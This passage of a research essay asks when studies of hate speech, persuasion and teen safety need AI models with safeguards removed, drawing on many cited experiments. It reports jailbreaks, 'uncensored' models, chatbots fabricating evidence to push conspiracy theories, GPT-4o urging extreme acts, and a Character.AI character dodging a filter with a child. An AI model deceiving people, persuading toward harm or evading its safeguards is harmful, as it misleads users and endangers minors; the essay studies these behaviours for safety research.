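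That figure is correct for the study's mixture of hostile and friendly requests, most of them inside a jailbreak, but few people are interested in that mixture. GPT-5-nano gave 315 harmless answers and gpt-oss-20b gave 316. Both numbers are very close to the 306 plain requests for neutral or friendly text, so both models probably refused nearly everything inside a jailbreak. If so, the jailbroken requests mainly tested whether the models recognised two old jailbreaks. Only the 306 plain hostile requests resemble what an ordinary user might type.

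| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any request | 1,836 | 0.16% |
| A hostile request, with or without a jailbreak | 918 | 0.33% |
| A plain hostile request | 306 | 0.98% |
| A wording of the hostile request | 3 | 63% |

A limit of 0.98% still leaves room for almost 10,000 hateful posts per million requests of this kind.

The last row matters most for generalising from the study. It used only six base requests, and the three hostile ones were near-synonyms that asked for something toxic, harmful or negative about a group. The researchers sent these three 306 times with different group names, which reveals little about how models respond to other wordings. Suppose each wording either always or never gets hateful text out of a model, and the researchers picked their three at random. Even if 63% of all possible wordings worked, there would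 be a 5% chance of picking three that did not. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since a model that refuses one blunt request is likely to refuse others like it. But people also ask for jokes, stories, song lyrics and campaign leaflets, and the study has no data on any of these. It also does not cover groups outside its list of 34, which matters because models can protect some groups well and leave others exposed, according to *Safety Is Not Universal* by Brito, Rios and colleagues.

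The labels behind the zero are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked the judge's labels for 100 of GPT-5-nano's answers and found no errors. By the same rule of 3/*n*, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 55 of the 1,836 answers. Mislabelled hate is unlikely in a set of mostly refusals, but the judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-5-nano, and both could miss the same subtler hostility.

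A lab that wants a more useful limit should vary its requests. Sending 306 different hostile requests once each takes as many queries as sending three requests 102 times each, but it gives a limit that applies to the whole range of requests from which the lab drew them. The lab needs only an ordinary account that the company will not close for sending them.

### Downloadable models as a source of hateful text

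Other models can write the hateful text that GPT-5-nano would not, and some, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, can do so without having their safeguards removed. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that none of the open-source models it tested refused a prompt about a well-known antisemitic conspiracy theory.

When a model does refuse requests, somebody has often published a version that is less likely to. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names and descriptions of repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for terms that suggest weakened safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43 million recorded downloads. There are fewer distinct models than repositories, because many repositories hold the same model compressed for different computers, and one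 account had published 1,593 of them. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count will include some models that people had adapted for storytelling without changing their refusals.

Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The unmodified models complied, fully or partly, with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its judgement of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's for 99.7% of a sample of 300. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the modifications had not broken the models.

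Hate speech is an important exception to this average. The modified models answered a much smaller share of prompts about bias and stereotypes than of other unsafe prompts, and compliance rose less in this category than in any other. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter these models may concentrate on removing other kinds of refusal. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test used 50 prompts spread over five categories. Still, a lab that downloads an "uncensored" model for hate speech research should test it on a sample of its own requests before designing a study around it, since an ordinary Mistral model might work better.

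The supply has grown since then. NPR's May 2026 article *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counts more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The title is too strong if these models resemble those in the 2025 survey, which still declined a fifth of the prompts. NPR also describes legitimate uses, such as helping law enforcement simulate possible attacks. Anyone can already download these models, so a lab that uses one adds little to what is in circulation.

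Studies of hate speech detectors often need only a small amount of hateful text. In the second half of *HateBench*, Shen and colleagues tested whether small automatic changes to the wording of hateful posts could hide them from detectors. They started with 120 samples that all three detectors had flagged. Between 73% and 98% of the altered posts escaped detection, depending on the method and the detector. Becker and colleagues repeated the test with 120 samples from their own dataset, nearly all of which must have come from downloadable models, and found the same overall pattern. They also found that OpenAI's newer detector was slightly harder to fool than the old one. None of this work required a company to lift a safeguard, and platforms can use the results directly.

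The replication also found a flaw in the original test. For OpenAI's detector, Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold to select the samples than to judge the results, so six of the 120 samples counted as successful disguises before anyone had altered them. With newly selected samples, the success rates fell by about six percentage points on average. The correction required the original samples but did not require access to any particular model.

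### Whether the findings carry over to leading models

A downloadable model is a good substitute for a leading model only if detectors treat the two models' text similarly. The original HateBench scores give reason to doubt that they always do. On text from Dolly2, the detector Moderation scored higher than TweetHate, by 0.852 to 0.787, but on GPT-4's text TweetHate scored much higher, by 0.824 to 0.658. A researcher who tested the detectors only on Dolly2's text would therefore have chosen the wrong one for GPT-4's, while one who used Vicuna would have ranked them correctly. The researcher could not have known beforehand whether Dolly2 or Vicuna would better predict the ranking on GPT-4's text, since both are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

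Some of the difference may come from the swearing that the jailbreaks brought out in GPT-4. But the scores also varied widely among the small models. Perspective scored 0.885 on Vicuna and 0.715 on OPT, an older model whose answers were often hard to follow. The human labellers agreed least on OPT's answers, so Perspective may have scored low there because the text made little sense. Low scores on OPT and GPT-4 can have different causes, and a study of one small model is not enough to predict how well a detector will work on a large one.

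The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the closed ones, according to NPR, which cites this year's *International AI Safety Report*. The models that academics can afford to run are much smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good home graphics card, and the open models in published language research have a similar median size. A university that wants to know what a leading model could write would have to rent the hardware for a much larger open model, and perhaps also remove its refusals.

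Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of hate. For crude abuse, the gap in skill hardly matters, because a 2023 model can already insult a group of people and existing detectors catch most of the result. Subtle hostility is harder to detect. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a 2026 benchmark of hostile arguments that stay within platform rules, on which many systems that catch explicit hate failed. Writing a reasonable-sounding case against a minority, adapted to a particular forum and its readers, takes more skill than writing an insult. A leading model would probably differ most from a small one on this task, which the HateBench requests did not test.

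Before asking a developer for access, a researcher can check whether open models are an adequate substitute by testing detectors on the output of open models of different sizes. If detectors do steadily worse as the models get larger, there is good reason to think that a leading closed model's output would be even harder to detect, and the researcher has a specific case for testing one with its refusals off. If the scores are flat from 8 billion parameters to several hundred billion, the open models are probably good enough. Using several models from one developer would make the comparison cleaner, because their training differs less.

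### Uncensored models as detectors

Some researchers want to use a model without safeguards to recognise hate speech rather than write it. They think safety training makes a model overcautious or politically slanted, and that an uncensored model would judge posts more objectively. Older studies gave this some support by finding two opposite faults, either of which would make a detector unreliable. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) concluded that alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants, had reduced models' ability to detect obvious racial slurs. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 too readily labelled posts as hateful when they only hinted at hate.

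Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared aligned and uncensored models directly in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*. Under a strict standard, the aligned models classified 69.0% of the texts correctly and the uncensored models 64.1%. The difference in consistency may matter more to researchers. When Selvaganapathy and Nasim assigned the models a political persona, the uncensored models' classifications shifted with it much more readily than those of the aligned models. A detector whose classifications depend on its assigned politics is unreliable for measuring hate speech, although the same flexibility might help someone simulate how different readers would react to a post.

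The size of the advantage is uncertain. It was nearly 15 percentage points in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint, where the aligned models scored 78.7%, but about 5 in the published version. The study also compared models as people deploy them, which may differ in more than their safety training, and the researchers warn in the published version against crediting the result to alignment alone. Testing one model before and after removing its refusals would be a cleaner experiment, and anyone with a downloadable model could run it.

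Neither kind was very good. Both had trouble with irony, were less accurate for some targeted groups than for others, and expressed far more confidence than their accuracy justified. Still, the result undermines the assumption that removing safeguards makes a model more objective. Becker and colleagues' work with GPT-5-mini also casts doubt on it. The model kept its ordinary safeguards and still labelled thousands of hateful texts with few answers in the wrong format, and on the original dataset its F1 score of 0.865 was about equal to that of the best dedicated detector. It was too strict, as one would expect from the older research, but it is not clear that lifting the safeguards would have helped, and a researcher can measure and correct for the strictness by labelling a sample by hand.

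### Human-written collections and gated datasets

Researchers who need hateful text but don't care who wrote it can use existing collections of posts. The human posts in *HateBench* came from one such collection, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which covers the same identity groups. Human posts are also harder for most detectors to classify. A platform whose filter scores 0.68 on human posts already has an urgent problem, which it can work on without a language model.

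Shen and colleagues note that some of these collections contain no hate speech about refugees, so researchers can't use them to measure how well a detector catches it. Machine-written text can fill gaps like this because a researcher can request the same number of samples about every group. In the replication's dataset, between about 39% and 55% of the samples about each of the 34 groups were hateful. With that coverage, a lab can check whether a detector is unfair to some groups. When Becker and colleagues did so, they found that nearly all their detectors flagged large numbers of harmless statements about gay people, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. They traced this to the thresholds they had chosen, since the problem disappeared when they used the original study's results.

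Becker and colleagues keep their code and their dataset of machine-written hate speech on Zenodo, a public research archive, and require people to request access before downloading the files. Other labs can reuse the thousands of abusive texts instead of generating their own, and the researchers keep some control over who receives them. A recipient could still pass the files on, as with any data that one lab gives another.

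A saved dataset can also preserve text that a model no longer produces, such as the 321 hateful samples from GPT-4. The replication could not get any new ones, but it ran the old ones through OpenAI's latest detector and updated versions of others. TweetHate again did best on GPT-4's samples, though its score fell from 0.824 to 0.746. Researchers who lose access to a behaviour can therefore keep testing defences against it if someone recorded it in time, but nobody has such a record for GPT-5-nano.

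Shen and colleagues left the refusals out of the files they released, which seems reasonable for a test of detectors, since a refusal contains nothing to detect. But without those 703 texts, Becker and colleagues could not find out why OPT's refusals had dropped from 703 to 24 when its weights had not changed. If the texts had been released, they could have run their judge on them and seen within minutes whether it labelled them differently.

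## Misinformation research and experiments on persuasion

Saved text, which serves hate speech researchers well, is of little use for studying how a chatbot changes someone's mind in conversation. Safeguards rarely interfere with such a study when the model argues for the truth. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within two weeks of each event, a chatbot tried to talk them out of this suspicion. Their belief fell about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

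It is harder to test whether a chatbot can spread a false belief as easily as it can correct one, because the model has to argue for false claims. If it often refuses, researchers could underestimate how persuasive lies are.

### Stripped and ordinary GPT-4o

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. A revision in July 2026 added a fourth experiment and brought the total to 3,996 participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating their belief again.

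The chatbot in the first experiment was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research group, had retrained to almost never refuse requests. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the ordinary model, but with instructions to make only accurate claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
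|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stripped | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.55 | −10.98 |

The ordinary GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations when instructed to, and it changed people's beliefs nearly as much as the version without safeguards. Removing the safeguards was therefore unnecessary for this model and this task. The researchers could not have known that from the ordinary model alone, even with 97% compliance. Their automated check recorded whether the model's first substantive reply attempted to persuade, and a model can do that while leaving out its best arguments. The comparison with the version without safeguards makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was leaving out much.

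The comparison does not rule out a small effect. The stripped model raised belief by 1.7 points more than the ordinary one. If people's responses varied about as much as they did in the fourth experiment, the margin of error on that difference is roughly three points, so the stripped model could be four or five points more persuasive, or slightly less persuasive. The two versions also had separately recruited groups of volunteers, and the stripped model wrote about 820 words per conversation, against 1,250 for the ordinary one. Retraining may have changed the model's style as well as its refusals. A helpful-only version from OpenAI might have avoided that change in style.

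Other labs can learn from the order of the experiments. A team that began with the ordinary model would have seen very few refusals and could have collected most of its results without special access. It would have needed the model without safeguards only to check whether the safeguards were weakening the arguments.

### When the model had to tell the truth

The third experiment could be run with an ordinary account because it added a restriction, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Under this instruction, the model raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.55 points, less than half its previous effect, while its arguments against them worked almost as well as before.

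There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. For the overall average to be 4.55, the remaining 85.2% must have raised belief by about 7.8 points:

(0.852 × 7.8) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.5

The ordinary model's effect without the restriction was 11.9 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for about four points of the drop and non-compliance for about three. The revised paper attributes the reduction largely to non-compliance, which seems to understate how much less persuasive the model was without invented evidence.

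Even so, the model could mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. A safeguard that checks each claim separately would miss this, and researchers can only study the problem with a model that will argue for a false conclusion.

### What GPT-5.2 would not do

For the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models then available, all with their developers' default safety settings. The 1,272 participants again heard a case for or against their chosen theory, and the instructions again allowed invented evidence. These are the results when the models had instructions to argue for the theory:

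| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Anthropic, xAI and Google had evidently not trained these models to refuse this kind of request, or the training had not worked. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive, although the groups were too small to rank the three with confidence.

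When asked to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 refused outright in 15.6% of the conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so participants came away believing in it less. This is a useful finding about the public product, and only a test with safeguards on could have produced it. But it does not show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it argued for the theory.

The average change in belief mixes the two kinds of conversation:

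average change = (share that complied × change in those) + (share that did not × change in the rest)

For GPT-5.2, that gives −14.0 = 0.214*x* + 0.786*y*, where *x* is the change in belief when the model complied and *y* is the change when it did not. If *y* was −17, then *x* was −3, so the model was unpersuasive even when it argued for a conspiracy. If *y* was −23, then *x* was +19, which would make it about as persuasive as Grok. Both values of *y* are plausible because the other three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when instructed to argue against a theory.

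The researchers have the transcripts and can calculate *x* directly, but only from about 34 conversations. These conversations are not a random sample, because GPT-5.2 chose which theories to argue for, and recruiting more volunteers would not remove that bias. Outsiders therefore cannot measure GPT-5.2's capability with an ordinary account. OpenAI could settle the question by supplying a helpful-only version of the model for the same experiment.

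The value of testing this is debatable. Three rival models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, so GPT-5.2 could probably do about the same, and a regulator worried about AI-written conspiracy theories already has enough evidence from the other models. The result would be more useful to someone assessing how much depends on OpenAI's safeguards, because it would show how much a jailbroken GPT-5.2 could raise belief.

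Later OpenAI models may also behave differently. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), which simulates the spread of false claims among AI agents, had ten models write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times and Claude Opus 5 three times. The other eight, including the newer GPT-5.5, never refused. The count covers only explicit refusals, and GPT-5.2 mostly changed sides without refusing, so GPT-5.5's apparent reversal of that behaviour may not be real. Asking a model to write a post for a simulated network also differs from asking it to mislead a real person in conversation. A team that relies on refusal counts should read a sample of the posts to check which side they take.

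### Protecting the volunteers

An experiment of this kind deliberately gives people false beliefs, so the researchers had to protect participants whether or not the model had safeguards. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and the researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. An earlier persuasion experiment, run on Reddit users without their consent, drew severe criticism.

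Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then had a second conversation with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim, and rated their belief a third time. In most cases the correction left them believing the theory less than they had at the start.

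That makes the experiment much easier to justify, though the volunteers gave their last rating straight after the correction, so how long it held is unknown. Beliefs planted in conversation can last. In a separate study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Following up with the conspiracy volunteers after a month would show whether the correction lasts at least as long as the false belief would have.

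The fourth experiment also tested whether volunteers would spread what they had heard. Publishing conspiracy theories would have harmed people outside the study, so participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share them. When the AI had argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it had argued for one, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither rise was quite statistically significant. People apparently became more willing to believe a theory without becoming much more willing to promote it.

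Mock posts measure what people intend to share, and they might behave differently on a real account. But earlier research has found that these intentions are informative about real sharing, and a model with fewer safeguards would not have made the measure more realistic.

The stripped model was tested with the same procedure as the others, including the warning and the corrective conversation. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed all four experiments as exempt under a single protocol. If OpenAI supplied a helpful-only GPT-5.2, researchers could protect volunteers in the same way. These protections would not stop someone on the research team from misusing the model.

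### Tests without human subjects

No ethics committee is likely to approve an experiment in which a chatbot tries to recruit volunteers for a terrorist group, even if the volunteers are carefully debriefed afterwards. FAR.AI avoids this problem by measuring whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the model under test talks to a second model that plays a sceptical user, and a third model judges whether each message tries to persuade. The test covers 600 statements in six groups of 100, from harmless opinions about food to conspiracy theories and calls for serious violence.

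All the models argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. They differed on the most extreme topics, which included mass murder, torture and human trafficking. GPT-4o tried to persuade in more than half of these cases, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30%. The judge was less reliable on extreme topics, where it agreed with human labellers on 77% of the messages they checked, compared with 84% overall. With four alternative judges, GPT-4o's rate on the same conversations was still between 56% and 65%.

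FAR.AI also found that GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the acts in the extreme group, but tried to persuade someone else to commit those acts in 59 of 100 cases when researchers told it to. Developers who tested only for direct help would have thought the model was safe on these topics.

These findings are about propensity, so FAR.AI needed only ordinary paid access to the closed models and its own copies of the open ones. Kowal and colleagues used the stripped GPT-4o for two other purposes. They ran it through the test for comparison, and on the extreme topics it attempted persuasion 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of crime, compared with 48% to 91% for the ordinary version. The safeguards therefore made some difference on these topics, unlike in the conspiracy experiments.

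FAR.AI also used the model with its safeguards removed to write the 100 extreme statements, because ordinary models tend to refuse. This saved time, but a researcher could have written 100 one-sentence statements by hand in a day or two. Without this model, FAR.AI could not have made the comparison but would still have had its main result.

The result was useful to at least one developer. FAR.AI shared an early version of it with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for extreme acts less often than earlier versions, by more than 50 percentage points.

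The improvement did not carry over to Google's next model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme statements, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Gemini's rate also depended on its reasoning setting and the instructions. It was about 90% on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that described the exchange as research, gave a rate of 75%.

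In the same retest, GPT-5.1 declined to argue for conspiracy theories only 15–20% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 did not argue for them in almost four fifths of its conversations with the conspiracy volunteers. OpenAI may have changed the model's training between the two versions, or the permission to invent evidence may have made GPT-5.2 less likely to comply. Running both versions on both sets of instructions would separate these explanations, if OpenAI still offers both models.

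Researchers can lose access to old model versions. Some of the Gemini versions FAR.AI had tested were no longer available by February, and Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data. A promise to keep each version available for a year or two would help this kind of research more than switching off the models' safeguards.

Open-weight models don't have this problem. In a five-week course project in early 2026, Begmuratov repeated part of the FAR.AI test on four of them and found that they argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. The project also found that small models' safety training worked less well in Uzbek, which suggests that English-only tests miss some of the risk. Anyone who can run a small model could extend this work to other languages.

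A helpful-only model would produce arguments for extreme positions, but researchers still could not ethically test whether those arguments persuade people. They have to infer that from milder subjects, such as conspiracy theories and party politics.

### Persuasion on ordinary political issues

The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in *Science*, is about party politics. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The issues came from mainstream British debate, so the models were unlikely to refuse.

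The team downloaded several sizes of the open Llama and Qwen models and trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences between them mostly reflected their size. It used closed models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, as their developers sold them. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers trained a separate program to predict which replies would change people's minds. The model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program picked one. This method also works on closed models, because it doesn't require access to their weights.

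With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinion by about 9 percentage points, up from about 6, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a summary from the publisher of *Science*, leads with the finding that even small open models can be effective persuaders. The closed models gained less, 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the closed models' replies varied less, which left the program less to choose from.

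Packing a conversation with factual claims persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to their values, but it also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The team tested whether the false claims themselves persuade people by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasiveness did not change significantly, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how much lying adds to persuasion. The effect was much larger for GPT-4o, which became less persuasive when it had to stop inventing evidence for conspiracy theories. Both results could be right, because there are usually more true facts to support a mainstream policy than a conspiracy theory.

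Lifting safeguards would probably have made little difference to these findings, since the models were already arguing as instructed. The largest gap in the study concerns training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although OpenAI had apparently changed only the post-training. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also much less accurate. The researchers could not tell which part of OpenAI's training was responsible, and access to a helpful-only model would not have helped them find out. They would have needed OpenAI's training records or copies of the model from different stages of training.

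*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many studies cover only one family of models or an earlier generation, and that few compare AI directly with real campaign advertisements. Researchers can fix both problems with ordinary access to models and enough money for volunteers.

Researchers also disagree about how much these laboratory effects matter. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will go on seeing little political news and that it will be difficult to change public opinion durably on a large scale with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues concede part of this. Their volunteers were paid, talked for nine minutes on average, and might never have started such a conversation at home. A study of how often people discuss politics with chatbots in everyday life might answer this objection, but access to a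 more persuasive model would not. Such a study would need usage data from the companies.

### Political posts from downloadable models

Someone running a propaganda campaign may need only short posts, not a conversation, and a downloaded model leaves no record with an AI company. *How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 31 open-weight models write such posts. The researchers wrote 90 opinions on ten American political topics, with nine positions on each from extreme left to extreme right. Every model had to write ten engaging posts of up to 280 characters for each opinion, which made 900 posts per model. Another model scored the posts from 0 to 9 for how faithfully they expressed the opinion, and the researchers divided each model's average by 9 to get a figure between 0 and 1.

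The mean score was 0.853 with a plain request. Nearly all the models expressed left-wing positions more faithfully than right-wing ones, particularly on immigration and LGBTQ rights. Ruiz and colleagues also tried seven simple wording changes meant to overcome the models' reluctance. Three raised the mean score, the best of them to 0.936, and four lowered it. A change that worked on one model often failed on another of similar size.

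The researchers had full control of the models but chose not to retrain them to remove safeguards. They also excluded "uncensored" versions published by others, because the alterations would have made the results harder to interpret. Including these versions could not have changed the main finding much. The plain request already achieved 85% of the maximum score, so a propagandist would gain little on average from a model that never refused. The gain would be larger for some models and for extreme right-wing posts, which many models wrote badly.

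The reason they wrote those posts badly is less clear, because refusals and posts that missed the point both scored zero. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored only 0.252, while OLMo-2-1B, a model of the same size from another developer, scored 0.965. Refusals are the likelier explanation for such a large gap, but the scores alone can't confirm it. The cause of the left-right difference is uncertain for the same reason. Extreme right-wing posts about immigrants or gay people are more likely to amount to hate speech, so refusal training may affect them most. Alternatively, the models may have seen fewer such posts in training and be worse at imitating them.

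The researchers could first count refusals separately in the existing posts, which requires no new access. If refusals explained only part of the difference, the researchers could remove the refusal behavior from a few of the models and run the test again.

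## Research on dangerous role-play

In some research on dangerous role-play, researchers pose as vulnerable users, such as teenagers in crisis, to find out how a chatbot treats such users. These studies need the safeguards on, because real users would have them too. In other studies, the model plays an extremist, an abuser or a patient in crisis, so that researchers can study how such people behave or professionals can practise dealing with them. Safeguards are more of a problem in these studies, because the model may refuse to play the part.

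### Researchers posing as teenagers

About seven in ten teenagers use AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents know. Torney (2025) gave these figures to the US Senate in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, on behalf of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families. Most of these parents therefore rely on the companies' safeguards without knowing it. Several groups have tested those safeguards by posing as teenagers.

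An early example was the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one asking about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about drugs and alcohol. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that each persona had 20 prompts, fixed beforehand. The group judged more than half of 1,200 responses dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Each prompt received an average of 20 answers, which matters because a chatbot can answer the same question safely one time and harmfully the next.

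The group, which has since renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, ran a new test in October 2026, which Brinsa describes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers set up four free ChatGPT accounts, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and registered each user as 13 years old. They asked the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for each question, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

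The questions were deliberately risky, so this isn't the rate at which ordinary teenagers get harmful answers. The group's own researchers also decided which answers were harmful, and some of those answers included crisis resources alongside the dangerous information. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that testers do not apply this method consistently across AI products.

The group's earlier research is helping Oregon sue OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The claim about misleading parents depends on how ChatGPT behaves with its safeguards on.

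In November and December 2025, the same group and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Eight were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, also encouraged violence in seven cases, as IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports. The study collected just over 700 answers, so if each chatbot gave about the same number, Character.AI encouraged violence in roughly one in ten of its answers. A test that only checked whether a chatbot gave away dangerous information would have missed this encouragement.

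Brinsa describes another test of Character.AI, in which a character who gave his age as 21 had a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. After the company's filter blocked a message, the character tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat, although the conversation was already private. A single conversation cannot show how often this happens, but the researcher could only have seen it with the filter on, because the character was reacting to a blocked message.

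Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025. Anyone testing whether children can still get in would now have to register as an adult, as a child evading the ban would. Common Sense Media used this method to test ChatGPT, which is supposed to recognise young users from their behaviour. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, homework and summer camps. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's age when told they were 13, but it never moved any of the accounts into its teenage mode.

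### Tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can get an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a possible crisis. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports two tests of this feature. In one, testers created more than a dozen new accounts for four invented teenagers, each with a backstory and instructions on how the conversation should escalate. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

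The other test lasted for weeks, and its accounts did trigger alerts. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. The October test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm gives reason to doubt this.

| Test | Accounts | Use before the alerts | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, new accounts | More than a dozen | None | None |
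| Common Sense Media, July and August | One, aged 13 | Up to several weeks | Two, three hours and three days after the first crisis message |
| Common Sense Media, August and September | One, aged 13 | Up to several weeks | Two, each within an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm, October | Four, aged 13 | A few days at most | Three, to two of the four parents |

The British and Irish parents got their first alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so an account doesn't need weeks of history to trigger one. OpenAI gave a different explanation, telling Common Sense Media that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The Center for Countering Digital Harm had waited at least a day after linking its accounts. Some of Common Sense Media's new accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but others for longer,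 so the delay explains only some of the missing alerts. It also doesn't explain why the American and Canadian parents got no alerts, even though the researchers kept checking for at least five days.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that alerts varied across the four countries, but with one account in each country, the difference could easily be chance. A better test would open several accounts in each country and separately vary how long the accounts had been linked and how much the supposed teenager had already said about sensitive subjects. Removing the model's refusals would not help, because a separate detection system and human reviewers produce OpenAI's alerts. Outsiders would learn more from a record of which conversations reached those reviewers.

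The alerts can look better or worse depending on whether one counts prompts or parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) uses a figure from Common Sense Media's later test, which OpenAI disputes. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, but a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each one. The more serious problems are that neither alert showed when the conversation took place and that no further alert came as the crisis talk continued. Similarly, the Center for Countering Digital Harm says that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, yet two of the four parents did get a warning. Counting parents seems more sensible, since one alert is enough to make a parent act.

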